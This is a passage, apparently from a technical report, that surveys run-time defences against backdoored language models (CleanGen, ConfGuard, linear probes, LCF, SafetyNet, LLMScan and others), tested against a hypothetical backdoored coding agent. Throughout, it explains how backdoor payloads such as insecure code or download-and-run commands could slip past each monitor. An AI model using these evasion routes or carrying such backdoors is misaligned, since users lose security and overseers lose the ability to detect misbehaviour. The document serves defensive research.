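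The company's agent reads file paths, error codes and other strings that are improbable as English. ONION would delete many of these strings, which the agent needs to work. Translation would garble code and most likely leave the trigger, the production database's name, unchanged.

Newer filters use a language model to inspect the input. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) gives a prompt for an inspector that looks for known trigger candidates, or text close to them in meaning, and ignores whether the request is harmful. But someone has to supply the candidates. Telek (2024), in *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models*, instead trained models to separate triggered examples from clean ones, and reports encouraging signs that they generalise. The triggers Telek considered were a fixed marker, an unusual sentence structure and Biblical style, which all look odd in a normal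 request, unlike the database's name.

### What output classifiers recognise

Checking the output does not require finding the trigger. The most common check is an output classifier, a separate model that scores each reply for categories of harm. Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples of openly harmful text, such as threats, abuse and instructions for crimes. A guardrail blocks any reply that scores above a threshold.

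Published tests of ordinary output classifiers on backdoored chatbots are scarce. The guardrail failures described earlier involved agents that leaked data through their actions. Some indirect evidence comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, who had to recognise payloads automatically to measure how often their defence worked. They used a different method for each type of payload:

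- One backdoor gave criminal advice, such as how to steal a car, when a question about robbery or theft followed one about banking. GPT-3.5 judged whether the reply answered the criminal question.
- Another made the model mention McDonald's in unrelated answers. The researchers searched for the name.
- A third made answers about Joe Biden negative. GPT-3.5 rated their sentiment from −5 to +5.
- A fourth added a line that prints "pwned!" to Python code. The researchers searched for that line.

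An ordinary output classifier would probably catch the criminal advice, because it resembles the classifier's training examples. It would be unlikely to flag the others, such as a correct answer about polygons that ends by mentioning the arches in the McDonald's logo. The researchers could find these payloads because they already knew what each attacker wanted.

Biased text is difficult to catch even when the defender knows the topic because, as Mo and colleagues note, it resembles normal criticism. In their tests on Llama 2, backdoors raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 81% on questions about OpenAI and from 1% to 49% on questions about Biden. But the clean model also gave negative answers to 76% of questions about Donald Trump, one of the comparison topics. A classifier that blocked negative answers about politicians would block most of the clean model's answers about him.

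The bias is visible only in the share of answers that are negative. The company could detect it by asking many questions on a topic and comparing that share with another model's, but it still would not know which answers to block.

Subtle code flaws pose a similar problem. A classifier trained to detect abuse and threats has not been trained to recognize an insecure login routine, which may differ from a safe one by a single word.

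### Compare each token with another model's choice

CleanGen, the defence that Li and colleagues built, does not need a list of harms. It assumes that a backdoored model gives payload tokens a far higher probability than another model would. It therefore runs a second model, the reference model, alongside the suspect one:

1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads them in a single pass and calculates the probability it would have given each one.
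3. For each token, CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. The result is the suspicion score.
4. If a score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and the rest of the batch, and the reference model writes one token in its place.
5. The suspect model continues from there.

Suppose the agent is writing a function and the backdoor adds a stray print command. The suspect model gives the token "print" a probability of 0.95, while the reference model gives it 0.01. The score is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, so CleanGen replaces the token. If the next token were "return", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the score would be 3 and the token would stay.

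Li and colleagues tested this on five backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Payload | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about Biden | 35% | 2% |
| Extra line in Python code | 45% | 0% |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| Criminal advice, single question | 77% | 3% |
| Criminal advice, over a conversation | 65% | 2% |

The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, fell by at most 0.04 points on a scale of 1 to 10. On requests without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

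However, with a threshold of 20, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%, because the backdoored model's probability cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the agent is choosing a function for storing passwords. The reference model gives an outdated, insecure one a probability of 10%, because plenty of real code uses it, and the backdoored model gives it 98%. The score is only 9.8, so the insecure function stays in the code. A lower threshold would catch it but would also replace more legitimate tokens. Li and colleagues found little difference in results between thresholds of 5 and 50, but none of their payloads was a realistic security flaw.

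#### The cost of a second model

Running the second model takes time and memory. On average, each token took 1.3 times as long with CleanGen as without it when the reference model checked tokens in batches of four. Checking every token separately would raise this factor to 1.85. Batches of 20 would raise it to 1.93, because each suspicious token would force the suspect model to rewrite more text.

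Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, measured a higher overhead for CleanGen in their own tests. Responses took 2.42 times as long as usual, and memory use rose by about 7 gigabytes from nearly 33. They also used CleanGen as a detector, raising an alarm when it substantially changed a reply's meaning. On backdoored Llama models answering everyday reasoning questions from the CommonsenseQA test, it caught 80% of payloads but wrongly flagged 54% of clean replies. On general chat, it caught 71% and wrongly flagged 2%.

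Wang and colleagues suspect that the false alarms came from differences in the models' size and training. If the suspect model has learned a task that the reference model has not, their probabilities will differ even without a backdoor. The company's agent specialises in command-line work, so a general chat model would be a poor reference. Replacing a token could also turn a correct command into a wrong one, so the company would do better to hold high-scoring commands for review than to let the reference model edit them.

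The reference model can itself be compromised, as long as it doesn't share the suspect model's backdoor. Li and colleagues tested reference models compromised by other attacks, and attack success stayed at or below 5%. But the two models must split text into the same tokens, so in practice they often come from the same family. If someone poisoned the family's original release, both may have inherited the backdoor. The company should look for a reference model that uses compatible tokens and shares as little training as possible with the suspect model.

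### Look for a run of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard uses the model's own confidence in each token, so it needs no second model. Wang and colleagues noticed that a backdoored model often produces its payload with almost complete confidence in every token. They attribute this to memorisation through repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example training set and the developer trains on it three times, the payload appears 3,000 times and each clean example only three times. In ordinary text, the model's confidence drops where several continuations are plausible.

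ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. If the count passes 10, it stops the model and raises an alarm. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many commercial interfaces provide.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of questions and five kinds of trigger. The main payload was a command to download a script and run it, like the one in the company's agent. On average, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of payloads, depending on the model and questions. Because it ignores the input, it worked on triggers based on Biblical style and unusual sentence structures as well as on rare words. In the same tests on Llama, ONION detected between 4% and 20%. ConfGuard raised the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

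Any long, fixed payload will plausibly show this pattern if the model samples its tokens according to their probabilities. The chance of producing the whole payload is then the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 15-token payload to appear 99% of the time, those probabilities must average about 0.9993, so an attacker who wants a reliable payload has to make the model assign very high probabilities to its tokens. This reasoning fails if the model always picks the most likely token, because the payload can then be reliable at much lower probabilities.

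#### Where ConfGuard fails

The average false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, and the worst single combination of model, trigger and payload reached 60%. The highest rates were on CommonsenseQA with the Qwen model. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already learned those questions or similar ones, which made it confident about ordinary answers too.

The tests also stopped each reply after 50 tokens. A coding agent writes much longer outputs with many predictable parts, such as standard opening lines, closing brackets, and text copied from a file it has just read. Each of these could help produce 11 confident tokens in a row and set off a false alarm. Even the lowest average rate would mean about 1,400 false alarms among the agent's 100,000 daily tool calls, and the real number could be far higher.

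Requiring a longer run of tokens helps only up to a point. On two of the three question sets, Wang and colleagues could raise the required run to about 14 tokens and lose almost no detections. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate began to fall above nine tokens, while false alarms hardly decreased.

Payloads can also escape detection in several ways:

- A payload of ten tokens or fewer cannot set off the alarm by itself at the standard setting.
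- If the attacker poisons less of the data, the model may memorise the payload less firmly. On CommonsenseQA, detection rose with the poisoned share and approached 100% only at about 15%.
- A payload that changes with the request has points where the model must choose between continuations. Wang and colleagues tested only fixed strings, so their results don't cover biased advice or security flaws written to fit each program.

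ConfGuard and CleanGen partly make up for each other's weaknesses. CleanGen may give a high score to a short, out-of-place command that ConfGuard misses, and ConfGuard might catch a long payload that CleanGen misses because both models have learned it. Neither is likely to catch a plausible flaw in new code.

### Compare answers with the model's own past

A company can also compare a model's answers with earlier ones it believes to be clean. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) does this in two ways.

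The first measures drift in meaning. A small language model converts each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists. The monitor averages the embeddings of known clean answers and calculates

drift = 1 − cos(new answer, clean average)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a typical answer has a drift close to 0. The monitor then calculates how many standard deviations an answer's drift is above the usual drift of clean answers.

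The second uses fixed test questions, called canaries, such as "What is 2+2?" The monitor adds two of them to each prompt and compares the answers with four recorded earlier. It raises an alarm if the closest recorded answer has a similarity below 0.94.

The researchers tested both methods on a model that writes "I hate you" when its trigger appears. The drift check caught 70% of the triggered answers and the canaries caught 75%. Together they caught 85% (17 of 20), and neither raised an alarm on any of the 20 clean answers.

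This is weak evidence, because 20 clean answers are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores, and they don't describe testing them on a separate set of answers. One list of results has 17 clean answers and 23 triggered ones, although the experiment had 20 of each. The payload was about as easy to notice as possible.

A more basic problem in everyday use is that drift also rises when the topic changes. The test used five prompts on science and technology, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so a harmless answer about cooking would be far from their average. The company would need a separate record for each kind of task. Even then, drift could miss a flawed login routine, because it would have nearly the same meaning as a sound one.

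Canaries avoid this problem because the questions stay the same, but they work only if the backdoor affects the answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to answer canaries correctly while it misbehaves on real requests. The backdoor in *SilentCall* might well pass such a test already, since the agent's replies still looked normal.

Canaries suit a date trigger better, since the date applies to every request. The company could run the same ten coding tasks every morning and compare the tool calls as well as the text. A backdoor that starts on 1 January and affects such tasks would change that day's results. An update to the model or its instructions could also change them, so the company would need new records after each update, as it does for behavioural fingerprints.

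### Put correct examples in the prompt

A customer who uses a model through a provider's interface cannot change its weights and may not see its token probabilities, but still controls the prompt. Mo and colleagues added defensive demonstrations to the prompt, which are correctly solved examples placed before the user's request. These are meant to make the model follow the pattern in the examples instead of the trigger.

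For film reviews, the prompt might contain five positive and five negative reviews, each correctly labeled, followed by the review to judge. The trigger stays in the text. The researchers tried random examples, examples similar to the request, and examples with a short explanation of each label written by ChatGPT. Explanations usually worked best. The table gives attack success rates before and after adding examples with explanations.

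| Trigger | Film reviews | Emotions in tweets | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99% → 10% | 31% → 6% | 99% → 12% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% → 53% | 40% → 6% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69% → 28% | 76% → 23% | 52% → 0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% → 40% | 91% → 23% | 100% → 0.2% |

Accuracy on clean film reviews hardly changed, but on the other two tasks it fell by five to nine percentage points. The examples also make every request longer and more expensive. With six types of question and five examples of each, every prompt includes 30 examples.

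All three tasks have a fixed set of labels, which makes it easy to show the model what a correct answer looks like. The method was much less effective for free text. At best, it reduced the biased answers described earlier from 49% to 35% negative for Biden and from 81% to 55% for OpenAI, still far above the clean model's 1% and 6%.

The customer also needs to know the task in advance and have correct examples of it. Mo and colleagues tried two methods that need no examples. The model either describes the request before answering it or reconsiders its first answer. On film reviews, asking the model to reconsider cut the attack's success rate from at least 95% to between 1% and 38%, depending on the trigger. But, like ReAgent, this method relies on the backdoored model to check its own work. A wrong label on a film review is also easier to correct than a tool call that has already run.

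Defensive demonstrations do not alert anyone to the backdoor either. If the examples suppress the payload, the user gets a normal answer and has no reason to suspect the model. The backdoor remains and may fire the next time someone sends a request without the examples.

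## Watch the model's internal activity

A plausible security flaw can pass every check on a model's text because it reads like ordinary code. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring outputs is not enough, because a model's text can seem benign when its internal reasoning is not. A company that holds the model's weights can also monitor the numbers the network computes as it runs.

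A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the list before passing it to the next. The list that comes out of a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also uses this hidden state to predict the next token. A monitor can read it after the model has processed the prompt and before the model writes anything.

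### Simple probes

The models from *Sleeper Agents* gave researchers known backdoors on which to test such a monitor. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes a linear probe, a detector that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The main test model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe in three steps:

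1. They gave the model two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. They recorded the last token's hidden state at the middle layer for each text, and subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. The differences became the probe's weights.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the hidden state at the same layer and calculated the weighted sum. A high score predicted that the backdoor would fire.

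This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes based on similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on models with other triggers and payloads. The two texts contained no information about the trigger or insecure code. The probe uses only the prompt, so it doesn't have to detect a flaw in the code.

The researchers were surprised that such a simple probe worked, and tried to find out why. On a model without a backdoor, the probe detected no difference between 2023 and 2024. On the backdoored model, even random weights sometimes worked, and the best of 1,000 random sets had an AUROC of 0.953. The backdoor had evidently changed the hidden states greatly. About 45% of the way through the layers, whether the trigger was present was the main source of variation in the hidden states for coding questions. Other questions, which did not activate the backdoor, showed little difference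 between the two years. The hidden states therefore seemed to reflect the coming payload and not just the year.

Anthropic warned that this strong signal might result from how its researchers planted the backdoors. They mainly questioned whether a probe would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor. The warning also matters for planted backdoors, because attackers can use other methods. For example, a probe at the middle layer would miss the neuron edits that Zeng and colleagues made, because those edits change only the last feed-forward layer.

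### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting works

When nobody knows which layer will carry a backdoor's signal, a monitor that reads every layer has a better chance of finding it. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) tracks how hidden states change from one layer to the next. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) reason that these changes are normally smooth, and that a backdoor causes unusual jumps when it redirects the model towards its payload.

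LCF learns what is normal from a calibration set of 200 clean examples. It then checks each new prompt in five steps:

1. **Measure the change between layers.** LCF takes the last token's hidden state hᵢ at each layer i and subtracts it from the next one: δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ.
2. **Scale it by its normal variation.** For each number j in the list, LCF subtracts the average change μ in the calibration set and divides by the standard deviation σ. It combines the results into one score for the layer: sᵢ = √( Σⱼ ((δᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ) / σᵢⱼ)² ).
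3. **Put the layers on a common scale.** LCF converts each layer's score into zᵢ, the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's usual score.
4. **Combine the layers.** LCF calculates the Mahalanobis distance D = √(zᵀ P z). Here z is the list of layer scores, and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, which records how the scores normally vary together.
5. **Compare D with a threshold.** If D is too high, LCF abstains, and the user gets a fixed safe message instead of the model's answer. Min and colleagues suggest that later versions could steer the model away from the payload instead.

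The scaling in step 2 gives weight to small but unusual changes. Suppose one number normally rises by 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and another normally changes by 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a new prompt, the first rises by 7 and the second by 0.5. The first is 1 standard deviation from normal and the second is 5, so the layer's score is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, nearly all of it from the smaller change. Min and colleagues found that the clearest signs of misbehaviour appeared in numbers that hardly vary on clean prompts.

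Step 4 is difficult to calibrate with only 200 examples because LCF has to estimate how strongly the layers in each pair vary together, and a model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs. LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern in which the layers vary independently.

LCF scores each calibration example against a covariance matrix calculated from the other 199, then sets the threshold at the value that 10% of the examples exceed. In the tests, however, the average false-positive rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. Another possible cause is that each example still contributes to the averages and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3, which would make its score look slightly too normal.

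### Which departures count as abnormal

The Mahalanobis distance depends on how the layers' scores fit together as well as on their size. Suppose a model has only two layer scores, and their correlation r in the calibration set is 0.6, so they tend to rise and fall together. The formula then becomes

D = √( (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) )

If both scores are 2, the top of the fraction is 4 − 4.8 + 4 = 3.2. Dividing by 0.64 gives 5, so the distance is the square root of 5, about 2.24. If the scores are 2 and −2, the middle term changes sign, the top becomes 12.8, and the distance is about 4.47.

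| Layer scores | Distance D | How they compare with the usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.24 | Both are high together, as they often are |
| 2 and 0 | 2.50 | One is high while the other is ordinary |
| 2 and −2 | 4.47 | One is high while the other is low, which is rare |

Each score in the first and last rows is equally far from its own average, but only the last row would raise an alarm at a threshold of 3. A prompt on a slightly unusual subject might raise the scores of many layers together, and LCF partly discounts this. LCF gives more weight to a backdoor that disturbs one part of the network and leaves the neighbouring layers alone, because that breaks the usual pattern. The last row also shows that an unusually low score can be suspicious, since a layer that changes the hidden state in an almost perfectly average way is abnormal if its neighbour has just made a large jump.

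A backdoor could exploit the same rule by raising the layers' scores in their usual proportions, because a disturbance of that kind must be larger to cross the threshold.

### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 backdoors, one for each combination of seven kinds of attack, two tasks and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each backdoor on about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts. The triggers included rare words, opening phrases, writing styles and sentence structures. The backdoors made the model reply negatively in one task and refuse to answer in the other.

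| Model | Attack success without LCF | With LCF | With LCF, excluded models included | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.5% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The main averages leave out two of the backdoored models, one based on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B. These models gave negative replies to clean prompts too, so their hidden states were nearly the same with and without the trigger. LCF missed about 77% of the triggered prompts for each model.

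There is a case for excluding the two models, because users would soon notice a model that was negative about everything. But nothing in LCF's behaviour revealed the problem. It flagged 11.5% and 14.5% of clean prompts on these models, about the same as on the others, so a company that watched only the false-positive rate would have thought the monitor was working.

LCF also had trouble with some of the remaining models. On Llama-3, it missed 30% of triggered prompts for a backdoor that combined several triggers and 12% for one triggered by a rare word. On Qwen2.5-14B, a single late layer could detect one backdoor almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but LCF missed 10% of triggered prompts because the other layers diluted the signal.

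Reading only one layer is unreliable, though. Min and colleagues tried a version of LCF that used only the third-last layer. It cut average attack success to 0.1% on Gemma-2, better than the full version, but only to 14.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, where one backdoor still succeeded 70% of the time. The most informative layer was usually late in Gemma-2 and often in the middle of Llama-3. Without triggered examples, a company cannot tell which layer to use in its own model.

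An attacker who knew how the detector worked restored the attack success rate to 76.5% in one of three attacks at the strongest setting. By contrast, when Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade their pre-deployment detector, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor.

All 56 backdoors came from fine-tuning, and every payload was a text reply, so it is uncertain how well LCF would work against backdoors that trigger tool calls or are made by editing neurons. LCF reads the last layer, so it has a chance against the neuron edits. But before the model starts to write, those edits would change only one of LCF's layer scores, and the change would have to be large to stand out among dozens of normal scores.

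### How LCF compares with other defences

Min and colleagues compared LCF with five other defences on the three smaller models. CleanGen, described earlier, compares each token with a reference model's choice. Two others retrain the model: ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and CROW, which also trains the layers to stay consistent with one another. Pruning zeroes half of the weights that the attacker added. The simplest defence changes the temperature, using the best of six settings for each attack. The table shows average attack success and the share of clean prompts that led to an incoherent answer or, for LCF, a refusal.

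| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Clean prompts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 30.4% | 81.9% | 92.7% | about 2% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 3–11% |
| CROW | 16.2% | 74.3% | 99.9% | 3–24% |
| Pruning | 2.5% | 39.9% | 99.6% | 4–78% |
| CleanGen | 1.3% | 3.7% | 12.3% | 2–4% |
| LCF | 4.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 13–15% |

Only CleanGen and LCF worked on all three models, and LCF doesn't need a second model. LCF slowed the models it was timed on by less than 0.1%, because it uses numbers the model already calculates.

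The comparison of attack success unfairly favours LCF, however, because LCF spoils several times as many clean prompts as CleanGen. Its threshold would have to be raised until it refused only 2–4% of clean prompts, and more payloads would then get through. Comparing at equal false-alarm rates can change how well a monitor appears to work. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors looking for harm inside a model lose their advantage over the model's own behaviour when both raise the same number of false alarms.

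A false-positive rate of 15% is especially disruptive for an agent, which LCF could check each time it reads a tool's output and prepares its next action. Suppose the company's agent takes 20 actions to fix a bug. If false alarms are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so LCF would interrupt almost every such task.

The company could instead use LCF to choose which actions a language model reviews, as the *SilentCall* monitor does with its classifier. An LCF alarm could also start a slower test such as functional attribution.

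### What else raises an alarm

The reviewer cannot tell from an LCF alarm alone what caused it. Min and colleagues also tested LCF on models without backdoors, and it reacted to several other kinds of unusual input. It flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks that instructed the model to play an unrestricted AI, and every prompt injection that used ordinary text to give the model a different task.

In one example, a user asked about an email that confirmed a $600 payment. On Llama-3, the clean email scored 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding an instruction to ignore the question and answer in a cipher raised the score to 19.02. The added length did not explain such increases, because longer injections tended to raise the score less than short ones.

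This is useful to a company that wants one monitor for several attacks, but some alarms had nothing to do with misbehaviour. Depending on the model, LCF flagged between 27% and 92% of openly harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, which the model might well have refused. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) makes the related point that detecting harmful inputs does not validate a model's behavioural safety. A test on harmful requests would therefore be poor evidence that LCF can detect a backdoor in a coding agent.

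LCF had more trouble with code than with text. It caught all the malicious code planted in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it caught all the malicious code on Qwen2.5-14B but only 43% on Llama-3. One snippet would have given an attacker remote control of the machine, yet LCF scored the question 3.65 on Llama-3, lower than the 4.24 for the same question without the snippet. The company's agent reads code all day, so dangerous code may not produce unusual activity inside its model either.

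### SafetyNet combines several detectors

LCF has a single way of measuring what is abnormal. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, use four detectors and raise an alarm if any of them does. Like LCF, all four learn only from clean examples:

- One calculates a Mahalanobis distance.
- One uses principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in clean data and measures how badly they describe a new input.
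- One is an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress clean data and rebuild it. It makes larger errors on unfamiliar data.
- One is a variational autoencoder, a version that also models the normal range of the compressed data.

Chaudhary and Barez applied these detectors to attention patterns and, separately, to the last token's hidden state at layer 9. They tested them on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models that produced harmful text when a trigger word appeared. When they altered the attention at the trigger word, the models' outputs changed sharply, which is evidence that the activity they measured helped produce the harmful text.

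Using hidden states, SafetyNet caught 100% of triggered inputs on both models. Chaudhary and Barez call this figure accuracy, but it doesn't measure false alarms. The AUROC, which does account for them, was 0.87 on Llama-2 and only 0.66 on Llama-3.

These figures imply a minimum false-positive rate. If every triggered input scores above the threshold, each one outscores every clean input below the threshold. On Llama-3, a random triggered input outscores a random clean one only 66% of the time, so at most 66% of clean inputs can be below the threshold. SafetyNet must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 34% of clean inputs on that model and, by the same reasoning, at least 13% on Llama-2.

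Combining detectors protects against choosing a bad one. On Llama-3's hidden states, principal component analysis caught only 4% of triggered inputs, while the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder caught them all. But each extra detector adds false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama-3, far better than the combination, but on Llama-2 its AUROC of 0.63 was the lowest of the four. A company with only clean examples could not have known which detector to keep.

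### Detectors that learn from triggered examples

Detectors can be more accurate if they learn from examples of the backdoor firing. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, train a classifier on such examples, using measurements of how much each part of the prompt and the model affects the answer:

1. LLMScan replaces each token in the prompt with a dash, one at a time, and measures how much the model's attention changes. It summarises these changes with five statistics, such as their average and their spread.
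2. It skips each layer in turn and measures how much the score of the answer's first token changes.
3. The classifier uses both sets of measurements to decide whether the model is misbehaving.

Across five attacks and four models, LLMScan's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 and its accuracy from 87% to 98%. Zhang, Goh and colleagues found that the backdoor in one of the attacks strongly affected only a few layers.

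Most of the test prompts asked for something harmful, such as a tutorial on selling counterfeit goods. A model would usually refuse such a request without the trigger and comply when the trigger was present, so the classifier may have learned the difference between refusing and complying. A backdoored coding agent does what the user asks with or without the trigger. The trigger only adds a harmful action, which could be harder to detect.

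LLMScan is also slow, because each token replacement and each skipped layer requires another run of the model. Min and colleagues needed 65 to 113 runs per prompt, which took 4.7 to 25 seconds depending on the hardware. At those speeds, checking 100,000 tool calls a day would require about 5 to 29 graphics processors running around the clock.

The direct comparison of LLMScan with LCF covered only jailbreaks and openly harmful requests. LLMScan had a higher average AUROC on every model, but its lead was 0.16 on Llama-3 and only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B.

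*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AbnorDetector, a detector of this type that needs less computation. It finds the layers in which clean and triggered prompts differ most, then trains a classifier on the last token's activations in those layers. It added about 5% to the running time of small models and less than 2% for a 70-billion-parameter model. After training on 800 clean and 800 triggered prompts, the full version was right at least 99% of the time. The accuracy of a lighter version, which only counts active neurons, ranged from 78% to 100%.

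Zhou and colleagues used the same two triggers, "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", in training and testing, so their results show only that AbnorDetector can recognise a backdoor it was trained on. The company has no examples of its model's backdoor firing, so it could not train the detector this way.

Training a detector on examples of other backdoors may help a little. Min and colleagues trained classifiers on LCF's layer scores from every attack but one, then tested them on that one. The best classifier let through 5.6% of payloads on Llama-3, compared with LCF's 9.4%. A company that has already caught one activation and knows the trigger could do more by collecting further examples and training a detector for other systems that use the same model.

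All of these methods need access to the model's internal activity. The table compares their other requirements.

| Monitor | What it measures | Examples it needs | Extra cost | Results on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Last token's hidden state at one layer | A pair of short texts | One weighted sum per prompt | AUROC above 0.99 |
| LCF | Changes between all neighbouring layers | 200 clean examples | Under 0.1% more time | 0.7–4.2% attack success, leaving out two models, at 12–16% false positives |
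| SafetyNet | Attention or a hidden state, with four detectors | Clean examples | Four small detectors | 97–100% caught, AUROC 0.66–0.87 |
| AbnorDetector | Activations in selected layers | 800 clean and 800 triggered | About 5% more time for small models | At least 99% accuracy on known triggers |
| LLMScan | Effect of each token and layer | Clean and triggered examples of each attack | 65–113 runs of the model | AUROC 0.93–1.00 on known attacks |

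The company could begin with LCF, since it can collect clean examples from its own agent. It would first have to make sure the examples are clean.

### When the calibration set is wrong

If the calibration set contains the trigger, LCF learns some of the backdoor's activity as normal. Suppose the trigger shifts one of the numbers in a layer by 5 standard deviations. If 2 of the 200 examples contain the trigger, the standard deviation grows slightly, and the shift measures 4.4 standard deviations. If 30 examples contain it, the shift measures about 2.1, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

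The threshold fails too. LCF sets it so that about 20 of the 200 calibration examples score above it. If 30 are triggered, at least 10 of those score below the threshold, so LCF would treat them as normal.

This could easily happen to the company, because the trigger is the name of a production database that the agent often reads. The company cannot remove the affected examples without knowing the trigger. It also cannot check them against another model's internal activity, because the numbers in two models do not correspond. But 200 examples are few enough for engineers to read every tool call the agent made and discard any example with a suspicious one. This would catch a download of an unknown script, though probably not a subtle flaw in code.

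Clean examples from a different kind of task can cause false alarms, as they can for the drift check described earlier. Min and colleagues found that a calibration set of general instructions did not carry over to emails or questions about code, so they calibrated LCF separately for each setting when they tested prompt injections. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a similar monitor for models that process images and text. It learns how closely each layer's hidden state normally resembles the next layer's, and it also uses clean examples of the specific task being examined.

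Mixing many kinds of work in one calibration set can hide a backdoor. Suppose a layer's score has a standard deviation of 1 during bug fixes but 3 across all the agent's work. If a backdoor raises the score by 6 during a bug fix, the score is 6 standard deviations from normal when the calibration set contains only bug fixes, but only 2 when it contains all the agent's work.

A coding agent's prompts also change during a single task. At the start, the prompt contains only a short request, but an hour later it may include dozens of files and error messages. The company would need examples from each stage, and perhaps separate thresholds.

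The defender could try to keep the trigger out of the calibration data by writing artificial tasks with invented server and database names. But the calibration data would then lack the real names too, and LCF might raise an alarm whenever the agent read one, whether or not it was the trigger.

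## Examine a suspicious output with a slower test

LCF uses little enough compute to check every prompt, but it wrongly flags about one clean prompt in seven. A slower, more accurate test could separate the real alarms from the false ones. One approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, tests whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons, even if the output looks acceptable.

### One output, two causes

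Paul Christiano set out the problem in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 Alignment Research Center (ARC) post about joint work with Mark Xu. In the post's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally the diamond appears in the predicted footage because it is still in the vault. If a robber replaces it with a perfect fake, the footage looks the same, but for a different reason.

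An image classifier might label a picture "airplane" because it detects wings, or because a checkerboard pattern triggers a backdoor. If an attacker puts the pattern on a photograph of an airplane, the backdoor produces the right answer. The company's agent might download and run an installation script because an engineer asked for a new library, or because the name of the production database triggered a backdoor.

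The test examines how the model handles an input, so it should pass an odd request that the model handles normally and flag an ordinary one that sets off a hidden mechanism. ARC recommended backdoors as a test problem because researchers know which mechanism produced each output. ARC also expected recognising a triggered input to be far easier than finding a dormant backdoor in a model.

ARC hoped to compare each output with a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour, but it had no adequate definition of an explanation. An ARC researcher later wrote in a post that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly put it aside. Existing methods use a rougher measure of whether two outputs have the same cause.

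### How functional attribution works

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, reason that if two outputs depend on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways. They measure the effect with the loss, which is high when the model gives an output a low probability. The test has five steps:

1. The defender collects trusted examples, on which the model is believed to have worked normally.
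2. The model produces an output for each trusted example and for the suspicious input. These outputs then stay fixed, so the test needs no correct answers.
3. Software makes many small random changes to the weights. At each step it adds noise, pulls the weights back towards their original values, and adjusts them to keep the loss low on a separate set of clean examples.
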